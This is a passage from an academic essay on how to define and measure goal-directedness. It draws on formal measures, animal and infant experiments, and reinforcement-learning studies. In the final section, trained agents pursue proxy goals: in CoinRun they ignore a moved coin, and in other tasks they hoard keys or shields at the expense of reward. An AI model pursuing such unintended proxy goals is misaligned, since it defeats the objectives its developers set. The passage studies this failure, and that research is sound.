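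One of their theorems explains why more data from building A would not help. If a system's decisions affect an outcome T only through an intermediate variable S, then the system's score for S, allowing any utility function over S, is at least as high as its score for T. In building A, the robot's movements affect whether the parcel arrives only through whether the robot visits the corner and comes back, so its score for delivering parcels cannot be higher than its score for making that trip.

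Their experiments contain a similar case. In a grid with a cliff and wind, they widened the goal area from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the score for the best goal a neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36. This was because the policy kept heading for the nearest squares of the goal area, so a goal narrower than the official one fitted its behaviour better.

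MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early action that takes them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that applying the measure to deliberately altered situations might separate true goals from those that fit by coincidence, but leave this to future work. Someone would still have to choose the alterations and how much weight to give each.

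### Counting the goals a policy would serve

Another approach, by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compares two ways of generating policies. One can pick a policy at random, or pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is best for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward, then best policy) / P(π₀ | random policy).

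Their toy worlds have ten states and four actions, which allow 4^10 policies, or about a million. If the method that starts from rewards produced a particular policy once in 10,000 draws, that policy would have a G of about 105. Since nobody can check every reward function, they train a classifier to estimate the probability c that a policy came from a reward function. Then G = c / (1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 means a G of 4. In a variant, only a few states or transitions have rewards, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

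Xu and Rivera suggest that goal-directed policies should be good for many reward functions, and that this indicates an ability to generalise across states and tasks. But being good for many reward functions in one environment is different from pursuing the same goal across environments. In their tests, the most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed took such actions less often and could reach more other states. A robot that keeps moving might therefore score well without pursuing any particular goal, while one that stands guard at a door in every building might score badly.

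They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, giving some a training signal from every token and others a signal from only one or ten. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell these apart when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, but whether that trace counts as goal-directedness depends on how closely a sparse training signal resembles a distant goal.

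### Intended results and side effects

The parcel robot's wheels leave marks on the floor, and it leaves them as reliably as it delivers parcels. A measure based only on how well an outcome predicts behaviour may struggle to say why the marks are not its goal. Ward and colleagues offer a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose that an agent chose policy π over an alternative π′. In simplified form, it intended an outcome O if

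E[U | π′, with O guaranteed] ≥ E[U | π],

and no smaller part of O would be enough. If O were going to happen anyway, in other words, the agent could have done the alternative and been no worse off.

Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 1 to the robot and the trip uses battery power worth 0.1. Making the trip is worth 0.9, and staying put is worth 0. If someone guarantees that the parcel will arrive, staying put is worth 1, so the robot intended the delivery. If someone guarantees only the marks on the floor, staying put is still worth 0, so the marks were a side effect. The definition requires the smallest sufficient outcome because guaranteeing both would also make staying put worthwhile, even though the marks add nothing.

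By contrast, a robot that values visits to the corner loses by staying put even if the parcel is sure to arrive, so the delivery is a side effect. The definition therefore distinguishes two robots that behaved identically in building A. The distinction depends on a situation in which the parcel arrives without the trip, which changes the link between action and result but requires no new building.

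One needs to know what the robot values before applying the formula. The company could put a parcel on the desk every morning and see whether the robot still sets out. If it stays put, that is some evidence that it wanted the delivery. If it sets out, it may value the corner, or it may have a fixed routine that doesn't depend on what is on the desk.

### What broad transfer implies

Some theorems assume that a system transfers and derive what else must be true of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider an agent that has to choose well when somebody intervenes on its environment. The agent produces a policy for each intervention, and its regret is how far that policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. They prove that if regret stays below a small bound δ across a very large family of interventions, the agent's policies are enough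 to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. As an experimenter varies the proportions of a mix of two interventions, the agent may switch from one decision to another. At that point the two decisions must be about equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough such equations determine the model.

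The theorem has important conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to learn anything.
- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions for special combinations of probabilities.
- The agent can take account of which intervention has occurred. The theorem therefore does not describe a frozen policy that nobody has told about the change.

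The first condition rules out the parcel robot, because its movements change where the parcel is. *General Agents Contain World Models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues in 2025, covers sequences of actions. It assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an instruction. Goals can be chains of up to n subgoals, and for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Then one can recover the probability p of each transition from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

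√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if p is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

This proof uses a choice between goals. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of attempts. We tell the robot to try it n times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot must signal its choice with its first action. If we raise k from zero, a competent robot will eventually switch from "more than k" to "at most k", and we can estimate how often the door opens from the value of k at which it switches. This method fails for goals that involve only a single step. Richens and colleagues show that the behaviour of an agent good only at such goals need not provide any useful information about the transition probabilities.

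The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that somebody could work one out from what the agent would do under various instructions. It does not show that the agent has a separate part that works as a map, or that it searches forward through one, as Butlin's condition for acting for reasons requires. An enormous table with the right entries would contain a model in the same sense.

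These theorems also concern success, whereas the kind of transfer that matters in this debate is continued pursuit of a goal. The robot that heads for the parcel and cannot open the door has kept its goal but fails the assumption of low regret. The 2025 result covers many goals in one environment, so a planner that knows only building A could meet its conditions there and still be lost in building B.

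Sufficiently broad success implies a causal model, but the converse holds only partly. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model provides enough information to work out good policies under all the interventions in question, and that small errors in the model lead to small regret. But a system can have this information without using it this way, so having a model implies neither success nor any particular goal. A weather simulator may contain an excellent model of the atmosphere and pursue no goal, and a robot with perfect maps of every office in the city might use them only to find north-east corners.

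These results show that if the standard for having a goal includes competent performance under almost any change, then anything that meets it has learned a good deal about how its world works. They do not establish that having a goal requires transfer.

### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

The robot's makers have the opposite problem, since they have observed it under only a few conditions and want to know what it will do under others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent has a model of the world that fits the environment where it was observed, and that it chooses whatever its model predicts will be best. The paper then derives bounds on how strongly the agent could prefer one action over another in a new environment. An observer can predict the agent's choice from behaviour alone only when the same action is best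 under every model consistent with the observations.

A simplified calculation shows how such a limit arises. The robot can deliver parcels by the stairs or by the lift. In building A, the lights are on only in working hours, when the corridors are also busy, so its experience there doesn't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the crowds. Suppose the lights are on during 80% of runs. The lights are on and the robot delivers the parcel in 72% of all its runs by the stairs, and in 50% of all its runs by the lift.

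In building B, the lights are always on. The robot cannot know how its dark runs would have gone with the lights on, since all of them might have succeeded, or none. The chance of success in its model could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 92% by the stairs, and from 50% to 70% by the lift. Even the lowest chance for the stairs is higher than the highest for the lift, so we can predict that the robot will take the stairs.

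Now suppose that the lights were on during only 40% of runs in building A, and that 36% of runs by the stairs and 25% of runs by the lift were both lit and successful. The ranges become 36% to 96% for the stairs and 25% to 85% for the lift. Because they overlap, the robot might take either route, depending on beliefs that never affected its behaviour in building A. More runs of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

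In this example, we know that the robot wants to deliver parcels and that it chooses rationally. Usually we know neither, so we are uncertain about the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. This is compatible with the theorems showing that an agent's behaviour under nearly every intervention determines its world model, because behaviour in one building usually fits many models.

The limit applies both if transfer is part of having a goal and if goals are inner states, because the observer sees only the behaviour. Looking inside the robot could help on either view.

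### Whether goal-directedness is an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective and that a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections involve odd cases, such as a mouse searching a grid that has no cheese. Every policy does equally well at getting cheese there, so even a mouse that wanders at random seems to count as fully directed towards something it cannot get. MacDermott and colleagues answer this by proving that a system scores 0 if its decisions can't affect the utility function, because the only policy to compare it with is the uniform one. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour would be equally goal-directed. That is true but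 not very damaging if the score measures evidence, since a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The same holds for their example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because its behaviour can only show what it wants when its choices affect the outcome.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Any goal that can be described by a list of conditions has a variant with one more condition, and it is hard to say in general which of them the mouse has. One can design a test for each distinction, such as swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but the distinctions never run out. As Rajcic and Søgaard emphasise, someone has to decide in advance which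 variables to model. Kenton and colleagues similarly concede that if their model leaves out what an agent ultimately wants but includes its causes, those causes will show up as the agent's ends. A model of building A with no variable for the parcel could therefore make the corner look like the robot's ultimate goal.

Other agents make the calculations harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the number of strategies to consider grows very quickly. This is a good reason not to trust simple models of crowded environments, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still be objective.

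Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and tried to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded and that different weights can produce the same goal. The experiment supports the second conclusion better than the first, because sorting points into two classes is a weak example of a goal and raw weights are a poor place to look for one. Xu and Rivera could distinguish training signals using activity instead of weights, although it is doubtful that these were goals either. A mouse may also be looking for something yellow without representing it as cheese, in which case its surroundings partly determine what it is looking for.

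The best reply to the general claim is that a measure can be relative to a choice without being subjective. A car's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the road or to another car, but everyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. Similarly, everyone who uses the same buildings, time in each, variables and possible utility functions gets a score of 0.131 for the robot. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to appropriate settings.

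This comparison is imperfect because no rule converts the robot's score in building A into its score in building B, whereas someone who knows a car's speed relative to the road, and the other car's velocity, can calculate the relative speed without another measurement. The two robots in the table have the same score in building A, but in building B one scores 0 and the other 0.693. The company can therefore infer very little from a score alone about a building that was not in the mixture, even though the score is objective for the buildings that were.

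## Experiments on animals and infants

A rat cannot report what it wants, so psychologists change one thing about its situation at a time and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the rat had a goal. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed which changes to make. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments provide evidence that the animal believes the action brings about a certain result and wants that result. They also required that the belief and desire combine rationally to produce the action.

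*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Experimenters test the first by changing what the action does, and the second by changing how much the result is worth to the animal. Researchers who study habits usually call behaviour "goal-directed" only if it passes both tests, which is a stricter use of the term than "organised to bring about an outcome".

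Neither test requires new surroundings. The company could run both on the parcel robot in building A, one by having a clerk bring the parcel to the desk whatever the robot does, and the other by cancelling the order. The robot could therefore meet Heyes and Dickinson's standard even if nobody knew how it would behave in building B.

### When approaching food makes it disappear

On an omission schedule, the animal gets food only if it does not make a certain response. This is harsher than contingency degradation, in which food arrives whether or not the animal responds.

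*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes 40 trials with a single pigeon. The pigeon had come to peck at a small visual stimulus because food consistently followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pigeon kept pecking for a while, but the pecking died out as the stimulus stopped signalling food. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

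It seems more likely that the pigeon pecks at whatever signals food, regardless of what the pecking achieves, than that it pecks because it believes pecking produces food. Every time it held back and food arrived, it had evidence against that belief, yet those trials revived its pecking.

By this standard, the rats Hurley describes meet the belief criterion when they press a lever for food, but not when they approach the place where the food arrives.

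Researchers moved from mazes to levers partly because, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out, finding one's way to a place may depend on simple approach or on special mechanisms for dealing with space. If a rat stops going to the old place after someone moves the water, that may be weaker evidence of a goal than it first appears. The rat might approach any place it associates with water, even if approaching did it no good.

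### Making the food worse

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments that tested the desire criterion. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group got the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. Over several pairings, the rats made ill after eating came to eat fewer pellets. Back at the lever, they also pressed less than the comparison group.

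In tests of this kind, pressing produces no pellets, because otherwise the rats might stop simply because each press now brought them something unpleasant. To press less without that experience, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. The comparison group shows that the illness itself did not make the rats press less.

A version with two actions also helps to identify the goal. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which a rat might press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and then have its fill of one of them. If the rat is full of pellets and presses less but pulls as much as before, its pressing was directed at pellets and not at food in general. The result would not show whether the rat wanted the pellets for their taste or their nourishment.

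Rats don't always adjust at once, however. Hurley's rats immediately made fewer approaches to the feeding place, but they didn't press less for the devalued sugar until they had encountered it again. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the rat seems to need experience with the food to learn its new value.

The same thing happens when hunger or thirst changes the value of food. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press for food when hungry press less when full only after they have eaten that food while full. In another experiment, hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for sugar solution, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. The rats performed the action for the solution more often only if they had already drunk it when thirsty.

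This can probably be reconciled with Adams and Dickinson's result, because their rats went through several pairings of pellets with illness. From the second pairing on, a rat would have tasted the pellets after they had already made it ill, which gave it the experience it needed.

### Why one test is not enough

Two tests on the same kind of rat, working for the same sugar, can lead to opposite conclusions about which behaviour is goal-directed. An experimenter who devalued the sugar and tested the rats before they had tasted it again would conclude that approach was directed at the sugar and lever pressing was not. An experimenter who only changed the consequences of the responses would conclude that lever pressing was directed at the sugar and approach was not.

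One could respond by requiring both kinds of sensitivity, as Heyes and Dickinson do. Lever pressing then qualifies, but only if the rat tastes the sugar again before the test. This condition is justified, though it may look ad hoc, because tasting the sugar away from the lever teaches the rat nothing about pressing. If the rat then presses less, it must still be using what it knows about the lever.

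The delay shows that an animal's knowledge may not be available to all of its behaviour. The rats' approach changed at once, so in some sense they already knew that the sugar was bad. The parcel robot could have a similar problem if one part of its software recorded that the customer had cancelled the order, while the part that planned its route still used yesterday's list. It would be misleading to say simply that the robot knew or didn't know about the cancellation.

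These results also raise a problem for the claim that transfer is part of having a goal. Its defenders must specify which changes a system has to handle, and they cannot assume that a system that handles one will handle the others. If any single kind of sensitivity is enough, the pigeon's pecking may also count as goal-directed, provided that it declines when the food loses its value, but if perfect sensitivity is necessary, even the rat's lever pressing does not count.

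### The same lever in another chamber

After long practice, lever pressing can become a habit, so that devaluing the pellets no longer reduces it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments from Bouton's laboratory on how this happens and whether it is permanent. Bouton gives the example of realising, while driving to the laboratory one Sunday, that he had meant to go to the grocery store.

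Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats that can earn pellets throughout a long session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Thrailkill and colleagues instead rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, and the rats' pressing was still sensitive to the value of the pellets after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses.

Pellets became available at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, so about half of the tones ended without a pellet. When the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one pellet, but kept the total number of rewarded presses the same, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, which may be harder to ignore than a tone, rats formed a habit whether or not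 every signal brought a reward.

Steinfeld and Bouton then changed the context directly, using chambers that stood in different parts of the laboratory and differed in appearance, smell and feel. In each experiment, some rats got pellets paired with illness and others got pellets and illness on separate days. They did this in every chamber where they would later test the rats, since rats might not apply what they had learned about the pellets in one chamber to another. In some experiments, they also let the rats press without reward in a second chamber until the pressing had almost stopped. Some of the pressing returned when they moved the rats to a different chamber.

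| Training | Next phase | Chamber used for the test | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in chamber 1 | Unrewarded pressing in chamber 2 | 1 | Goal-directed |
| Long, in chamber 1 | Unrewarded pressing in chamber 2 | 1 | Habit |
| Short, in chamber 1 | Unrewarded pressing in chamber 2 | 3 | Goal-directed |
| Long, in chamber 1 | Unrewarded pressing in chamber 2 | 3 | Goal-directed |
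| Short in chamber 1, then long in chamber 2 | None | 1 | Goal-directed |
| Short in chamber 1, then long in chamber 2 | None | 2 | Habit |
| Short in chamber 1, then long in chamber 2 | None | 3 | Goal-directed |

"Goal-directed" in the table means that rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed the lever less than the comparison group in the same chamber. The pressing was a habit only in the chamber where the rats had long practised it. In chamber 3, where they had never pressed a lever, their pressing again depended on the value of the pellets.

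Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses but does not erase the earlier knowledge that pressing produces pellets, and that the suppression depends on the context. This conflicts with a recent model by Perez and Dickinson, which assumes erasure. Bouton's laboratory found that surprises could also undo a habit. For example, a single session with a different kind of pellet was enough, as was half an hour of eating an irrelevant food just before the test.

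These rats look less goal-directed in the familiar chamber than they are elsewhere. We suspect the opposite of the parcel robot, which we move to building B because its success in building A may make it look more goal-directed than it is. So a system that ignores the value of its results where it has practised most may still take that value into account in a new place.

A rat with an aversion to pellets shows that its pressing in chamber 3 is goal-directed by pressing less there. The pressing's dependence on the goal has transferred, but someone who only counted presses might conclude that the behaviour had failed to transfer.

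All these experiments on changes of chamber come from one laboratory. Some of the work on how habits form has independent support. Vandaele and colleagues found that rats form habits when the lever slides into the box, and Bouton's group later got the same result. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many other studies found no habit even after extensive training.

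The evidence from people is weaker. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long practice made people's responses habitual. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* then reported five experiments in which extensive practice failed to produce habits, two of them independent studies that used Tricomi's task. Bouton suggests that people may have formed habits but that some feature of the procedure switched them back. This is possible, but hard to test until someone identifies the feature.

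Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and classify goal-directed actions as habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this happens when devaluation is incomplete. People who still like the reward to some extent have a good reason to keep working for it. This is a serious problem for any experiment whose only evidence of a habit is the lack of a difference between two groups. It is less serious for Steinfeld and Bouton, because the same treatment reduced pressing in one chamber and not in another. Incomplete devaluation would explain their results only if the aversion was weaker in the chamber where the rats had practised most.

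Most of these results also compare group averages. If half the rats in a group stop pressing and the other half don't change, the average falls by half, just as it would if every rat halved its pressing. So the average alone doesn't show whether a particular rat has a habit, a goal or a mixture of the two.

### Sweets and numerals

The experiments so far change the place, the reward or what the action does. In Hurley's examples of reasons tied to one kind of context, the problem's subject matter changes but its logical structure stays the same.

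In Sarah Boysen's experiments, a chimpanzee called Sheba chose between two dishes of sweets by pointing. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other one. To get more, she had to point to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen, who had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4, then replaced the sweets in the dishes with numerals. Sheba began choosing the smaller numeral well above chance, without any further training. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba returned to pointing to the larger amount.

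Pointing to sweets may be like approaching food, which animals do even when doing so prevents them from getting any. Hurley prefers the interpretation that the numerals gave Sheba a reason she did not have when she faced the sweets. On a rival interpretation, she had the reason all along but could not stop herself from pointing to the larger pile.

Hurley cites two findings in favour of her interpretation. Replacing the sweets with rocks did not help the chimpanzees significantly, which is surprising if temptation was the only problem. Boysen also tested five chimpanzees on mixed pairs, with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Sweets ought to be especially tempting next to a numeral, yet three of the five did as well as with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, and Hurley notes that later work with mixed pairs gave different results.

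Experiments on children have not settled the matter either. In the "windows task", a child points to one of two boxes, and the experimenter keeps any chocolate in that box. The child gets the chocolate only by pointing to the empty box. James Russell and colleagues found that children under three kept pointing to the chocolate, even in a version with no opponent to deceive. In later work, three-year-olds did better if they had an ally or used an arrow on a dial instead of a finger. The arrow might help by making the problem more symbolic or by making the impulse to point at the chocolate easier to control. Another group failed to replicate the original result and found that three-year-olds could do the task.

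On either interpretation, Sheba presumably wanted more sweets throughout, so her failure with real sweets is no evidence that she lacked this goal. If the problem was self-control, she resembles the robot that cannot open the door. If she could not see that pointing to less would get her more, she had the goal but lacked a reason to point to less.

### Rivals and helpers

Hurley also discusses a pair of experiments on whether chimpanzees take account of what others know. In the first, someone hides food in one of two boxes while a helper watches, and the chimpanzee learns to choose the box that the helper indicates. Then the helper leaves, someone switches the boxes while the chimpanzee watches, and the helper returns and indicates the wrong one. The chimpanzee could work out that the helper is mistaken. Children over five generally choose the other box, but chimpanzees keep following the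 helper.

In the other experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The subordinate always sees where the food is. It goes for the food more often when the dominant did not see the experimenters hide it, or did not see them move it afterwards. The subordinate seems to be sensitive to what its rival knows.

Hurley speculates that chimpanzees might be able to reason about what others know when they compete over food but not when they cooperate. She acknowledges that subordinate chimpanzees in the competitive task may have learned something simpler, such as not to try for food if a particular rival was present when the experimenters hid it. The cooperative task is also harder, because the chimpanzee has to use the helper's mistake to work out where the food is, whereas the subordinate already knows and only has to predict what its rival will do. A better test would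 set chimpanzees the same problem with competitors as with helpers.

The evidence about human reasoning that Hurley mentions comes closer to this ideal. People see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to choose which to turn over to check the rule that any card with D on one side has 3 on the other. They should choose D and 7, but 90 to 95% choose D alone or D and 3. People get the answer right when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, but not when it says that anyone who meets the requirement gets the benefit. All these rules have the form "if p then q", so the change of subject matter seems to make the difference.

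### Reaching for the old hiding place

Infants make a mistake much like the robot's in the empty corner. In a task that Jean Piaget made famous, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the infant reaches there and finds it. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. Many infants of around eight to twelve months still reach for A.

Piaget thought that infants of this age do not yet understand that the toy's location is independent of their own actions. Adele Diamond attributed the error to limits on memory and self-control. She argued that the infant has to remember the new location while holding back a reach that has worked before, and that a longer delay makes this harder. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues argued that the earlier reaches leave a trace in the system that controls movement, which makes the infant more likely to reach towards A again.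 They found similar errors when infants had only lids to reach for and no toy was hidden, which is hard to explain as a mistake about where an object is.

These explanations differ on whether the infant was pursuing the toy. If Diamond is right, the infant has the goal but lacks a skill. If Piaget is right, the infant may want the toy without understanding, as an adult does, that it could be anywhere. On Thelen and Smith's account, the reach may not need a separate goal, although an infant can have a habit of reaching toward A and also want the toy.

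Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that infants who make the error do act for a goal. Their three minimal requirements are that the agent start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it, and end it in a way that makes sense given the goal, for instance by recognising success, persisting or giving up. An infant can meet these requirements without succeeding at a new hiding place. They attribute the error to a breakdown in coordination among the infant's goals and learned patterns of movement.

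The requirement about endings suggests that the company could test the robot by removing the parcel from the corner in building A. If the robot's goal is only to reach the corner, the missing parcel should make no difference to what it does next. If its goal is to get the parcel, it might look around, try another shelf or stay longer than usual. But a robot that turned round and left might still have that goal and be unable to search, so the absence of searching would be weaker evidence than its presence.

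### Whether unnatural tests are fair

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's method of attributing beliefs and desires. According to Heyes and Dickinson, one objection was that no hypothesis can be tested in isolation. If an animal fails a test, a researcher can always keep the claim that it acts on beliefs and desires by changing some other assumption.

Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and give an example. A researcher might switch rats from hunger to thirst, expect them to work harder for sugar solution, and wrongly conclude from their failure to do so that their behaviour is not intentional. The rats will work harder if they have first had a chance to drink the solution when thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson think researchers can also be too cautious about ruling out intentional explanations. If no result could count against an explanation in terms of beliefs and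 desires, we could give one for a sunflower turning to the light.

Allen and Bekoff also thought the method took too little account of animals' evolution and natural surroundings. In one experiment they discussed, chicks on an omission schedule kept approaching a food bowl even though this was the wrong thing to do. The chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which Allen and Bekoff suggested might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

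Heyes and Dickinson reply by pointing to the pigeon's cycles. If the birds merely failed to notice that holding back works better, success at holding back should at least not make them peck again, but it does. This is a good answer to the suggestion about the 30%, but it doesn't rule out every belief. The pigeon might believe that the stimulus means food is coming, and have a fixed tendency to peck at such stimuli. Heyes and Dickinson would say that this belief doesn't make the pecking rational, because it isn't about what pecking achieves.

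Allen and Bekoff also suggested that behaviour might fail these tests and still be a sign of intentional states, such as a bee's "cognitive map" of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that the map has meaning for the bee, and not just for the human observer, unless the bee uses it to act rationally. They argue that evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural conditions even if no beliefs or desires produce it. To tell the difference, researchers have to put the animal in situations where its actions no longer have their usual results.

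The same argument applies to training. The parcel robot looks rational in building A partly because the company rewarded it for doing what works there, so it makes sense to test it where the same actions no longer have the same results. But this supports treating transfer only as evidence of a goal, not as a requirement, since an animal could have a goal even if nobody ever tested it in an unusual situation.

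Allen and Bekoff's concern about natural conditions still matters for choosing the test. If Hurley's speculation is right, a chimpanzee's understanding of what others know would not show up in a cooperative task that chimpanzees rarely face. The test has to be unusual enough to separate the goal from whatever normally accompanies it, but familiar enough for the animal to use its abilities. Experimenters often cannot tell in advance whether a test meets both requirements, and the first person to test a thirsty rat with sugar solution would have had this problem.

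## Experiments that train artificial agents and then change their surroundings

Researchers who train an artificial agent in a simulated world control everything it experiences, so they can make two outcomes coincide throughout training, then separate them and see which one the agent pursues. Two 2022 papers established this method, one by Langosco and colleagues, which had been public in an earlier version since 2021, and one by Shah and colleagues. Other researchers have since repeated the best-known experiment and examined the internal workings of some of the trained networks.

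### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

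An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that it is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin lay in view behind it.

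Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner check by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had only been getting the coin by accident. But Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

Small changes to the training greatly changed the agents' behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then pursued it throughout the level. This kind of network can evidently learn to seek coins, but the original training did not require it to.

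Armstrong and colleagues were mainly testing a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent observed 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward, and produced two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then told it which was correct. After some more training with that goal, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is the company's own result, but the agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent had stayed at the wall, which is better evidence of coin-seeking than the higher score.

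"Reaching the right-hand end" is ambiguous too, since the agent might have been trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. During training, a part of the system called the "critic" estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, and the part that chooses actions learns from these estimates. The critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. An engineer who examined only the critic to find out what the system valued would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

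In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as a mistake only if its trainers wanted it to find lines, but the training was consistent with finding either lines or yellow things.

In the other experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was always useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It kept pursuing a means to reward after that means had lost its value, which is the kind of failure that devaluation experiments test for in rats.

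An agent can also change its own context. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Each training episode lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. It still collected more apples than an agent that sought only shields would have, so it was only partly pursuing the wrong goal. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had some experience without monsters and did not make this mistake.

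### Missing skills and missing goals

All these agents kept their skills in the new setting, or seemed to. Shah and colleagues wanted to separate such cases from those where the agent had lost the skills it needed, and their definitions depend on what a system can do after a little extra training:

- A system is *capable* of task X in setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to do X well there, compared with how long it would take to learn X from scratch.
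- Its behaviour is *consistent with the goal* of performing X in Y if one can view what it does there as solving X, meaning that it does X well without any further tuning.
- *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs if, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal.
- *Capability generalisation failure* occurs if the system is not capable of pursuing the intended goal in the test setting.

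On these definitions, a system's goals are relative to a setting. The parcel robot's behaviour fits two goals in building A, but only one of them if it goes to the empty corner in building B. This can happen without any change inside the robot, and Shah and colleagues do not require it to represent a goal internally. They therefore don't require behaviour to transfer for a system to have a goal, but they change the setting to find out which goals still fit.

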